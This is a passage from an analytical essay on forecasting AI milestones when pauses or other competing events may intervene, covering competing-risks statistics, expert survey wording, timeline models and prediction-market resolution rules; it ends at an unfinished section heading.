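Other intervening events can produce the opposite error. Investors are more likely to abandon AI if progress is slow, so suppose the 0.20 hazard is for a permanent collapse in funding and applies only in the slow world. The milestone then has a 69% chance in futures without a collapse and a 10% chance in futures with one. That gap overstates the effect of a collapse. Preventing it would raise the milestone's chance only from 50% to 54%, because most of the futures with a collapse would have missed the deadline anyway.

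### Learning that no pause happened, and preventing one

The framework of Young and colleagues gives different notation to learning that an event did not happen and preventing it. Let Y be 1 if the milestone happens within five years, and let D be 1 if a pause does. Pr[Y = 1 | D = 0] is the probability of the milestone among futures that turn out to have no pause. Pr[Y^(d=0) = 1] is its probability if somebody intervened to set D to 0 in every future, including those that would otherwise have had a pause. In the example, the two probabilities use the same figures for each world but give them different weights:

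Given no pause: 0.27 × 86.5% + 0.73 × 22.1% = 39%

With pauses prevented: 0.50 × 86.5% + 0.50 × 22.1% = 54%

Learning that there was no pause lowers the chance of fast progress from 50% to 27%. Preventing a pause leaves that chance at 50%, because doing so does not change the technology.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how much this matters for patients. They studied 2,045 people with kidney failure who had started dialysis, of whom 749 later received a transplant. For a 50-year-old, they estimate a 43% chance of dying within ten years if transplants remain as available as they were, and 59–62% if nobody received one. Younger patients were both less likely to die and more likely to get a transplant. Learning that a patient never had a transplant is therefore some evidence that the patient is old, but abolishing transplants would not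 make anyone older.

Young and colleagues also distinguish two effects of a treatment. The total effect includes the treatment's effect on the competing event, and the direct effect is what would remain if the competing event were eliminated. They examine a trial of estrogen for prostate cancer, in which 26 of 125 men on a high dose died of the cancer, compared with 35 of 127 on a placebo. But 63 men on estrogen died of other causes, compared with 54 on the placebo. The total effect is to reduce the risk of dying of prostate cancer by roughly a quarter. If other deaths were eliminated, the estimated reduction would be only 2–9%. These estimates are very uncertain, but some of the apparent benefit may come from estrogen killing men before the cancer could.

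The same distinction applies if we treat the speed of AI progress as the treatment. Moving from the slow world to the fast one raises the actual-world probability of the milestone from 22% to 63%, a total effect of 41 points. With pauses prevented, the probability rises from 22% to 86%, a direct effect of 64 points. The 23-point difference comes from the pauses that fast progress triggers. Someone who looked only at how often the milestone arrived would therefore underestimate how much faster the technology had become.

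Young and colleagues need three conditions to estimate a no-intervention probability from data. The first, exchangeability, requires that among cases with the same recorded history, whether a competing event comes next is unrelated to when the event of interest would have happened. Here this holds if the forecaster knows which world each future belongs to. It would fail if governments paused because of secret test results that the forecaster's model left out. The second, positivity, requires that some cases with each history avoid the competing event. If governments were certain to pause as soon as AI could automate AI research, there would be no observed futures in which AI reached that point without a pause following. The third, consistency, requires a clearly defined intervention, and "no pause" is difficult to define.

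A forecaster with a simulation has an easier task than a statistician with patient records, because the forecaster can set the pause hazard to zero and run the simulation again. This gives the correct 54%, as long as the model of progress is right. Deleting every simulated future that contains a pause gives 39%. The two methods would agree if the hazards were independent, so a forecaster who deletes futures may not notice the mistake until the model includes reactions to progress.

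### What records of first events cannot reveal

Each of these histories involves two underlying times, the time at which the milestone would arrive if nothing stopped it and the time at which a pause would begin if the milestone did not come first. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that we could not tell whether these times depend on each other from records of only which event came first and when, even with perfect records of thousands of histories. For any pattern of first events and their timing, some model with independent underlying times reproduces it exactly.

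We can construct such a model for the two-world example. Among futures in which neither event has happened yet, the average hazard of the milestone starts at 0.225 and that of a pause at 0.10. Fast futures tend to reach one event or the other sooner, so slow futures make up a growing share of those that remain. After two years, 25% of the remaining futures are fast, and the average hazards have fallen to about 0.14 and 0.05. After five years, they are about 0.07 and 0.01. A single world in which the hazards follow these paths, and the milestone and the pause are independent, would produce the same first events at the same times and with the same frequencies, including the 43% actual-world probability.

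The two models give different probabilities of reaching the milestone within five years if there are no pauses. In the single-world model, the milestone's hazards add up to 0.652 over that period, so the probability is 1 − e^(−0.652), or 48%. In the two-world model it is 54%, because preventing pauses also keeps more of the fast futures going. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which treats each pause as censoring, is 48% in both models. A forecaster who censors simulated futures when a pause begins will therefore underestimate the probability in the two-world model.

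The error can be larger, and in the other direction. Tsiatis gives an example with two causes of death, where individuals who would resist one cause for longer tend to succumb to the other sooner. In one version of the example, the chance of dying from the first cause within five units of time, if it were the only cause, is 39%. The standard calculation, which assumes independence, gives 53%. Tsiatis also warns that an independent model can always match the observed deaths, so a good fit does not support the assumption of independence, although researchers often think it does.

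*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on individual characteristics can overcome the identification problem, for certain families of models. This requires many cases that differ in known ways, but AI has only one history. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the dependence between progress and pauses by judging how governments and companies will react.

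Records of first events can at least limit the answer. In 1976 the statistician Arthur Peterson published the bounds that now carry his name. If F₁(t) is the actual-world probability that the milestone comes first by time t, and F₂(t) the probability that a pause does, then:

F₁(t) ≤ no-intervention probability ≤ F₁(t) + F₂(t)

The lower bound applies if every pause happens in a future that would have missed the deadline anyway, and the upper bound applies if every pause happens in one that would otherwise have reached the milestone in time. In the two-world example, F₁ is 42.7% and F₂ is 15.8%, so the no-intervention probability must be between 43% and 59%. Both the 48% and the 54% are in this range.

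The width of the range equals the probability that a pause comes first, so the range can be too wide to be useful. With constant annual hazards of 0.20 for the milestone and 0.10 for a permanent pause, the range is 52% to 78% after five years and 63% to 95% after ten.

To choose a figure within the bounds, a forecaster only needs to estimate q, the share of futures stopped by a pause that would otherwise have reached the milestone in time. The no-intervention probability is then F₁ + q × F₂. In the two-world example, q is 1,156 out of 1,584, or 73%, while the independent model implies 33%. Forecasters should choose a high q if they expect governments to act only when the milestone is visibly close, and a lower one if they expect an early pause, perhaps after an accident with a much weaker system. In 2026, those calling for a slowdown cited the nearness of automated AI research, which makes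 73% more plausible than 33% for a deadline several years away.

### Is "no pause" definite enough to forecast?

Some statisticians would reject the whole question. *Multistate Models as a Framework for Estimand Specification in Clinical Trials* (2022) endorses three rules from Andersen and Keiding: don't condition on the future, don't condition on having reached a state that nobody can leave, and "stick to the real world". Three of the five probabilities in the example break the first rule, because each depends on a condition about future pauses that nobody can check today. The probability "if pauses were prevented" breaks the third. Someone who applied the rules strictly would keep only the actual-world probability.

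A pause can fail to happen for many reasons. AI progress may be too slow to worry anyone, safety research may have made a pause unnecessary, or the United States and China may negotiate and fail to agree. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) recommends pausing as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement, but resuming development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" if negotiations fail. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", yet has delayed a training run. A forecast that assumes "no pause" could refer to any of these situations, and AI would not advance at the same speed in all of them.

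The question "what if there were no pause?" can mean several things, so the best reply is to specify how the pause is avoided. In the two-world example, if a court removes the government's power to pause AI development on the first day and nothing else changes, the probability of the milestone is 54%. If companies avoid a pause by moving staff to safety work, which lowers the milestone's hazard in the fast world from 0.40 to 0.30, the probability is 50%. If there is no pause because progress turns out to be slow, the probability is 22%.

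The intervention should also be something that could happen. Young and colleagues discuss a study of infections caught in hospital, in which leaving hospital is a competing event. Doctors could keep some patients in longer, but they could not realistically keep in every patient who recovers. Similarly, a government might resist calls for a pause while AI is only causing alarm, but probably not after AI had caused a disaster. "No pause unless AI causes a major disaster" is therefore a more realistic assumption for a forecast than "no pause whatever happens". Gorfine and Nevo add that a forecast of this kind of process should specify its starting point, since preventing pauses from 2027 onwards is a different intervention from preventing them from 2029 onwards.

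van Geloven and colleagues give the strongest reason not to confine forecasts to the real world. A doctor who is deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the patient's risk without treatment. If the doctor instead sees a low risk that already allows for later treatment, and concludes that treatment is unnecessary, the risk will turn out to be higher than predicted. A government deciding whether to pause could make the same mistake. If it reads the 43% as the chance of the milestone without a pause, and rules out a pause partly because 43% seems tolerable, the chance becomes 54%.

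### Forecasts that make a pause more likely

Forecasts can also change the hazard of a pause by alarming their readers. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose short timelines assume no substantial slowdown, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If its forecasts help persuade governments to impose a delay, they will help make that assumption false. The milestone would then not arrive on time, even if the forecasts were right about the technology.

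Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction performative if it can influence the outcome. They call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made.

For example, suppose the milestone's hazard is 0.20 a year, and the hazard of a permanent pause is 0.40 times the probability a well-known forecaster publishes for the milestone within five years. If the forecaster ignores pauses and publishes 63%, the pause hazard becomes 0.25 and the true probability falls to 40%. If the forecaster publishes 40%, readers are less alarmed and the true probability is 46%. The fixed point is 45%, because publishing 45% makes the pause hazard 0.18, which gives the milestone a 45% chance.

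Under the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, the forecaster's best report in this example is about 46%, slightly above the fixed point, and the true probability is then 44.5%. The higher forecast provokes slightly more pauses, which moves the true probability further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. The distortion is small here, but it grows with the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired if this influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible for predictions with more than two outcomes, such as a forecast that gives separate probabilities to "milestone first", "pause first" and "neither". *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest.

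The no-intervention probability avoids part of this problem. In the example it stays at 63% whatever the forecaster publishes, because readers' alarm affects only the pause hazard. But readers may also respond by working faster. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, and compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat it as a target, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A short AI timeline could therefore raise both the milestone hazard and the pause hazard, much as in the fast world of the earlier example.

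## What expert surveys and timeline models assume will not happen

In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University asked 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence to forecast human-level AI "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median respondent saw a 50% chance of it by 2050. Later surveys have kept a similar condition, and at least one prominent timeline model now includes one. The condition moves the answer away from the probability that human-level AI will actually arrive by a given date and towards the probability that it would arrive if nothing intervened, but it is often unclear which events the condition excludes.

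### From "no catastrophe" to "no disruption"

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote the 2011 question and report their own larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups, including the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and had to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

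The two conditions exclude different events. A recession that halved research budgets would be a major disruption to science but hardly a global catastrophe, so the 2011 respondents, unlike those in 2012, had to allow for it.

AI Impacts, a research group, modelled its main question on Müller and Bostrom's. According to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the group chose a more demanding milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, partly because it feared that earlier respondents had pictured something less capable. The questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats Müller and Bostrom's sentence about disruption word for word. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey that used the sentence again, and compares the results of all three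 AI Impacts surveys.

| Survey | What respondents had to assume | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | No major negative disruption to science | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | No major negative disruption to science | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | No major negative disruption to science | 2060 |
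| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | No major negative disruption to science | 2047 |

The first two dates are medians of the respondents' answers. For the others, the researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves.

Grace and colleagues include the condition in their abstract: "If science continues undisrupted". But when they compare their estimate of 2047 with the Metaculus median, which was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, they discuss differences in method and definition and do not mention the condition. Metaculus users count a war over Taiwan or strict regulation as reasons for a later date, whereas the surveyed researchers were told to ignore at least the war.

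For questions about consequences, the surveys use a different assumption. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that the milestone will exist at some point, then asks how good or bad it would be for humanity. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Because that figure is conditional on the milestone arriving, a reader who wants the unconditional chance of such an outcome would have to multiply it by the chance that the milestone ever arrives, allowing for all possible disruptions, which the surveys did not collect.

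### The respondents who answered "never"

Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for a 10% chance, 7 (4.1%) for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

The exclusion hardly affects the 50% date. It affects the 90% date more, if it applies to the medians as well as the means. In that case, 2075 is the median answer of the roughly 142 people who named a year. Counting the other 28 as later than any date would put the median of all 170 about 60% of the way through those 142 dates instead of halfway, which would be later than 2075.

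Deleting the "never" answers has much the same effect as deleting simulated futures in which a competing event came first. An older poll, which Müller and Bostrom also report, shows this more clearly. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 123 people estimated when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 23 chose a period within the next 50 years, 50 chose a later one and 50 chose "never". The 23 who expected it within 50 years were 19% of everyone who answered, but 32% of those who did not choose "never".

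Someone might answer "never" for a 90% chance because they doubt that such machines are possible, or because they think a catastrophe could come first. Suppose a respondent is sure that the technology would work eventually, but sees a 15% chance that a catastrophe will permanently end scientific research first. Their actual-world probability levels off at 85%, so "never" is the right answer for 90%. If the same respondent follows the instruction to ignore disruptions, they will name a year. Müller and Bostrom did not ask people why they answered "never", so we can't tell how leaving out the 28 people affected the results. If all of them were thinking of catastrophes, leaving them out brings the survey closer to the no-intervention probability it was meant to measure. If they doubted the technology, leaving them out makes even the no-intervention date too early.

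Answers to another question suggest that many respondents were not very consistent. Asked which research approaches would contribute most to the milestone, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven answered "never" when asked by what year the milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, so most of those 30 either skipped that question or named a year.

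### Would a pause count as a disruption?

Read literally, the clause does not clearly rule out a pause in AI development. A ban on training the largest models would leave biology, physics and even most AI research untouched, so "human scientific activity" would continue. Researchers who favour a pause may also not consider it a "negative" disruption, while those who oppose it probably would. Two people who agree about the technology and how likely a pause is could therefore give different dates because they disagree about policy.

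There is still a reasonable argument for leaving pauses out of the answer. The questionnaire includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which suggests that the researchers wanted a forecast of technology, not politics. They were more explicit in a separate set of questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. In those questions, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year "if they chose to", and respondents should ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. A company's voluntary decision to stop therefore doesn't count against feasibility if it could build the system. The main question has no such instruction and is about the probability of the machine intelligence "existing", which a pause could prevent even if the technology were feasible.

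Events may also have changed how people read the sentence. In 2016, few respondents would have had a pause in mind. The 2023 survey took place in October, seven months after a widely publicised open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, so some of its respondents may have been the first to wonder whether the clause covered a pause.

Nobody seems to have tested how survey respondents interpret the disruption clause. Grace and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and students about the new questions in the 2023 survey, but the clause came from earlier surveys. The 2022 questionnaire has an optional box for comments on how the respondent interpreted the question, and those comments would be a good place to start. An experiment would be better. AI Impacts could tell half of its respondents to assume that no government restricts AI development, and the other half to allow for restrictions.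 It already runs similar experiments, such as asking half of its respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50% and the other half for the chance by a given year. In 2023, those who named a year put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

The 2023 survey allows a rough check on how much the whole clause matters, because the researchers attached it to only one of two very similar questions. The question with the clause was about machines that outperform humans at every task, and its 50% date was 2047. The question without it was about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and its 50% date was 2116. The researchers told respondents to ignore adoption in both questions, so the time companies need to adopt new technology should not explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not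 know what causes it, and they list the missing clause as one possibility.

Disruptions to scientific progress can't be the main explanation for the gap between the two medians. With a constant hazard, a 50% chance within 24 years of the survey corresponds to a hazard of 2.9% a year. For permanent disruptions to move the actual-world median from 24 years to 93, their hazard would have to be almost as high. Respondents would have to believe there was a roughly 50% chance that scientific progress would end for good by 2047. The 2016 results make this even less plausible. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years, the median answer was 10% for the question about all tasks and 0.01% for the one about all occupations. To explain that difference, disruptions would have to prevent the milestone in 999 of every 1,000 futures that would otherwise reach it in time.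 A more likely cause is that the respondents asked about all occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

Other kinds of wording can affect estimates even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that study, now has a regular panel of AI experts who divide their probability among whole scenarios. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the experts gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new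 cures for cancer.

Scenarios like these do not need a clause about disruption because a future with a long pause falls under one of the slower scenarios, unless the instructions exclude it. But readers cannot tell how much of the 28% is due to technical difficulty and how much to governments or companies holding the technology back.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The AI Futures Project's timeline model had the same ambiguity, and its members discovered that they had been resolving it differently. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues admit that they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting when milestones will actually appear or when they would appear if nothing held AI development back. Their supplementary materials implied that they had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but they "hadn't thought much about this", and some of them were explicitly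 assuming the opposite. They decided to make all later forecasts conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", and they edited the documentation to match.

The clarification makes the group's older forecasts harder to interpret. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the evaluation group METR had revised its measure of AI coding ability. By August, his median was November 2027. The group attributes its shorter timelines to better evidence. But if Kokotajlo's April forecast allowed for slowdowns, part of the change since then came from no longer allowing for them. The August update does not specify what each forecaster had previously assumed.

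The August dates for the Automated Coder, all on the new condition, are:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The condition is much harder to meet for the later dates. AI companies have to go at full speed for 15 months to reach Kokotajlo's median, but for 44 years to reach Lifland's 90% date, despite any elections, recessions or accidents in that time.

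Lifland and colleagues explain their decision only by saying that this kind of forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. There are good reasons to agree. The group's expertise is in AI research and computing, and readers who know more about politics can add their own estimate of a slowdown. The model can also now simulate the leading AI system's training run, so the group can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the available computing power. To do so, it needs a baseline without any such reductions.

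Readers usually want to know what will happen, and the group sometimes writes as though it were telling them. The title of its November post ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the condition about a slowdown appears only in the text. The group also recommends what its forecasts exclude, a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, one of its members, told Axios that this plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

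A forecast on this condition is also harder to check. In August, the group estimated that AI had been progressing at about 70–90% of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. If companies begin to hold back, that percentage will fall even if the group was right about the technology. Anyone checking the forecast will then have to estimate how fast AI would otherwise have progressed.

The condition itself is imprecise. Halstead suggests that AI systems may become limited less by their technical skill than by their judgement and alignment (how reliably they do what their developers intend). A company that delays a system because it cannot make it trustworthy enough to be useful has hit a technical limit, while a company that delays a useful system because it might be dangerous is deliberately slowing down. A company facing both problems might not know which had caused the delay.

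In November the group changed its wording to "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This excludes fewer scenarios than the August condition does if read literally. A war that destroyed chip factories in Taiwan would keep AI from advancing as fast as is technically feasible, but it would not be a deliberate slowdown. So a forecaster could ignore the war under the August wording but should count it under the November wording. Anthropic's six-week delay is deliberate but probably not substantial, so the November wording probably doesn't exclude it.

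### What the November forecasts leave out

The November update responded to a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even their model's most aggressive forecast.

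They then used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher, their name for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by AI companies' employees gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. The group also kept only the simulated futures from its existing model that matched METR's estimate, and half of these reach the milestone by February 2027.

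All of these methods assume there will be no pause, whether or not anyone states that assumption. A trend fitted to years when companies raced ahead can't be used to estimate the chance that they stop in a given year. Keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate doesn't help, because this selects for fast current progress and the model still includes no future pauses.

The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The phrase about a slowdown appears in the forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher, not in this one, but the August decision covers every forecast, so the condition presumably applies here too. It is also unclear whether other forecasters assume there will be no slowdown. Mowshowitz disagrees with the group and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He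 adds that timelines will become longer if companies or governments slow development. If his figure already allows for that possibility, he and the group may not disagree about the technology. For example, a 60% chance assuming no slowdown could easily fall to 45% once the possibility of a slowdown is included.

A reader can convert the group's forecast into an actual-world probability by rearranging the formula for the no-intervention probability:

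actual-world probability = no-intervention probability − q × F₂

Here F₂ is the chance that a substantial slowdown begins before the milestone and before 2028, and q is the share of those slowdowns that stop a milestone which would otherwise have arrived in time. The formula assumes that a slowdown lasts past the end of 2027, which is reasonable with only about a year to go. It also treats the group's figure as a forecast for a world in which somebody prevents slowdowns, and not as the chance among futures that happen to have none. Starting from 50%, the middle of the group's range, this gives:

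| Chance that a slowdown comes first | q = 50% | q = 75% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 42.5% | 40% |
| 30% | 35% | 27.5% | 20% |

Multiplying the 50% by the chance of no slowdown, as many people would, gives the first column. Those figures are too high if slowdowns mostly begin when the milestone is close. At q = 75% and a 30% chance of a slowdown, the group's range of 35–65% falls to 12.5–42.5%.

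It is hard to say which row is closer to the truth because no market or forecasting question matches the group's condition. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a thinly traded play-money market, stood at 23% in March 2026. To count, a moratorium must be a formal international agreement with serious enforcement, announced before 2034. If the hazard is constant, 23% corresponds to about 3.4% a year and a less than 4% chance before 2028, which would lower the 50% forecast by at most four points. But such a moratorium is only the most formal way AI development could slow down. Even at this low rate, the chance of reaching October 2070, Lifland's 90% date, without a moratorium would be only 23%.

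Prediction markets on individual companies give much higher probabilities, but for much smaller events. On 10 October, traders thought it 40% likely that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training*. The delay Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced on 30 November came too late to count. A pause by one company might slow the field only slightly if its competitors carried on.

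Opinion on this subject also changes quickly. In mid-2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) was 2.5%. That question was about a pause before 2026, for safety reasons, on all training runs above a certain size, so it is not directly comparable with Polymarket's. Still, anyone who used the Metaculus figure to adjust a timeline in mid-2025 would have had good reason to redo the calculation by October 2026.

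The AI Futures Project could avoid most of this guesswork by publishing, with each forecast, its own estimate of the probability of a slowdown. It has thought about the subject more than most of its readers. Even a rough figure would show whether its members disagree with each other about the technology or about politics.

### Multiplying in wars, pandemics and regulation

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took the opposite approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They put the intervening events into the forecast, each with a number. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at the cost of human labour or less. They split it into ten steps, estimated the chance of each and multiplied:

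| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| **All five technical steps** | **1.1%** |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
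| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **No derailment of any kind** | **38%** |
| **All ten steps** | **0.4%** |

The 1.1% for the technical steps is effectively a no-intervention probability, and the 0.4% is the actual-world one. Ruling out war, regulation and the other derailments would raise the forecast only to 1.1%, so derailment is not the reason it is low.

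The same derailment estimates would matter far more to a forecaster who is optimistic about the technology. If someone gives the milestone a 50% chance by 2043 if nothing interferes, and adopts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 38% chance of no derailment, the actual-world probability is 19%. Regulation alone would lower the 50% to 35%. Leaving such events out of a survey or timeline model can therefore change the probability by dozens of percentage points, though the change is less than one point in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own forecast.

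A common objection to forecasts of this form is that the steps are correlated. If AI research goes well enough to produce the algorithms, for instance, it will probably also help cut running costs and design better robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy: almost anything looks improbable when someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a moderate chance.

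Multiplying the average probabilities of steps can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them happen. Suppose a milestone needs five steps. In a fast world each has a 90% chance, in a slow world each has a 10% chance, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying five of these gives about 3%. The correct answer is about 30%, nearly all of it from the fast world, which contributes half of 0.9⁵. If the ten percentages in the table were separate averages of this kind, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0% to 16%, the chance of the least likely step.

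Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that each of their percentages is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, not a separate average. Multiplying such conditional probabilities is correct however strongly the steps are connected. In the example, the first step has a 50% chance. Each success is evidence for the fast world, so the chance rises to 82% for the second step, 89% for the third and 90% for each of the last two. The product is 30%, which is the correct chance that all five steps succeed.

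This makes the mathematics sound, but they may not have raised their estimates far enough at each step. The 16% for running costs, for example, applies only if researchers have already invented both the algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than people. Few forecasters have much practice at imagining such a world and estimating the next step from within it. An error of this kind would matter less for the derailments. Even if they overlapped completely, so that the chance of avoiding all of them was 70%, the final forecast would be only 0.7%.

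For regulation, the correlation may also run the other way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 70% assumes that the technical steps are succeeding, which is when calls for a slowdown are most likely. A forecaster who instead used the chance of restrictive regulation across all futures, including those where AI disappoints, would underestimate the risk that regulation prevents the milestone. The Manifold and Polymarket prices are averages across all futures.

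## Rules for settling a question when another event comes first

Staff at a forecasting platform have to settle a question before they can score anyone, so they must decide whether a pause counts as a disruption, which a survey can leave unclear. If another event comes before the milestone, they can settle the question as No, annul it, extend the deadline, or make "something else came first" a separate outcome. Each rule rewards forecasters for reporting a different probability. The examples below again use a hazard of 0.20 a year for the milestone, 0.10 a year for a competing event, and a deadline five years away.

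### Settling the question as No

If every failure to reach the milestone counts as No, a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the actual-world probability, which is 52%. Staff only have to check whether the milestone happened by the deadline, without defining a pause or deciding whether one has begun.

Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, has AI contracts that resolve to No if another event prevents the outcome in question. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a trading app's page for one of them, the contract pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI (artificial general intelligence). A pause, a war or OpenAI's bankruptcy would lead to No if it prevented the announcement. In April 2026 the price was 44%.

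A similar contract covers an announcement by any company. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists June 2026 prices of 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If no company has made an announcement by the start of the year, these prices imply a 19% chance of one during 2029 but only a 7% chance during 2030. Actual-world probabilities level off like this when traders expect that something may have blocked the milestone for good. Thin trading in the later contracts could produce the same pattern.

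Scores under this rule are a poor measure of how well forecasters understood the technology. Suppose a permanent pause begins in the second year and the question resolves No. A forecaster who reported 52% gets a Brier score of 0.27. A sceptic who reported 10%, believing that AI research had stalled, gets a better score of 0.01, even if governments paused because research was going so well.

When an event only delays the milestone, the best forecast also depends on when staff settle the question. It is 52% if they settle it as No as soon as a two-year pause begins. It rises to 57% if they wait for the deadline, because the milestone sometimes arrives in time after the pause ends.

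### Annulling the question

When staff annul a question, every forecaster gets the same result whatever they reported. Let a be the chance of annulment, p the chance of the milestone given no annulment, and r the probability that the forecaster reports. The expected Brier score is:

a × 0 + (1 − a) × [p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = (1 − a) × [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²]

Only (r − p)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. The chance of annulment therefore changes the expected score but not the best report. The same proof works for any proper scoring rule, because the first square bracket is then that rule's expected score for an event with probability p, which by definition is best at r = p. The proof assumes that the report cannot affect the chance of annulment, so it may fail for a forecaster influential enough to provoke a pause.

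In the example, if staff annul the question whenever a competing event comes first, a is 26% and p is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% expects a score of 0.156. If the same forecaster instead reported 52%, the overall chance that the milestone will happen, the expected score would worsen to 0.180.

Small changes to the annulment clause can shift the best report substantially. The wording "Annul if a catastrophe happens by the deadline" annuls the question even if the milestone came first, which lowers the best report to 63%, or to 44% if reaching the milestone makes a catastrophe four times as likely.

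Distant deadlines cause a different problem if staff annul a question whenever a competing event comes first. A forecaster then does best to report 93% for a ten-year deadline and over 99% for a twenty-year one. Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only in Yes or annulment, because they bias forecasts and create bad incentives.

Forecasters can also lobby for annulment. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion among the site's users, one commenter treats a trader's demand for annulment as a strong sign that the market should not end that way. The traders who most want their money back are usually the ones about to lose it. If staff may annul a question but don't have to, forecasters must also predict what the staff will do. If staff annul half of the cases in which a competing event comes first and settle the rest as No, the best forecast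 is about 59%.

### Extending the deadline

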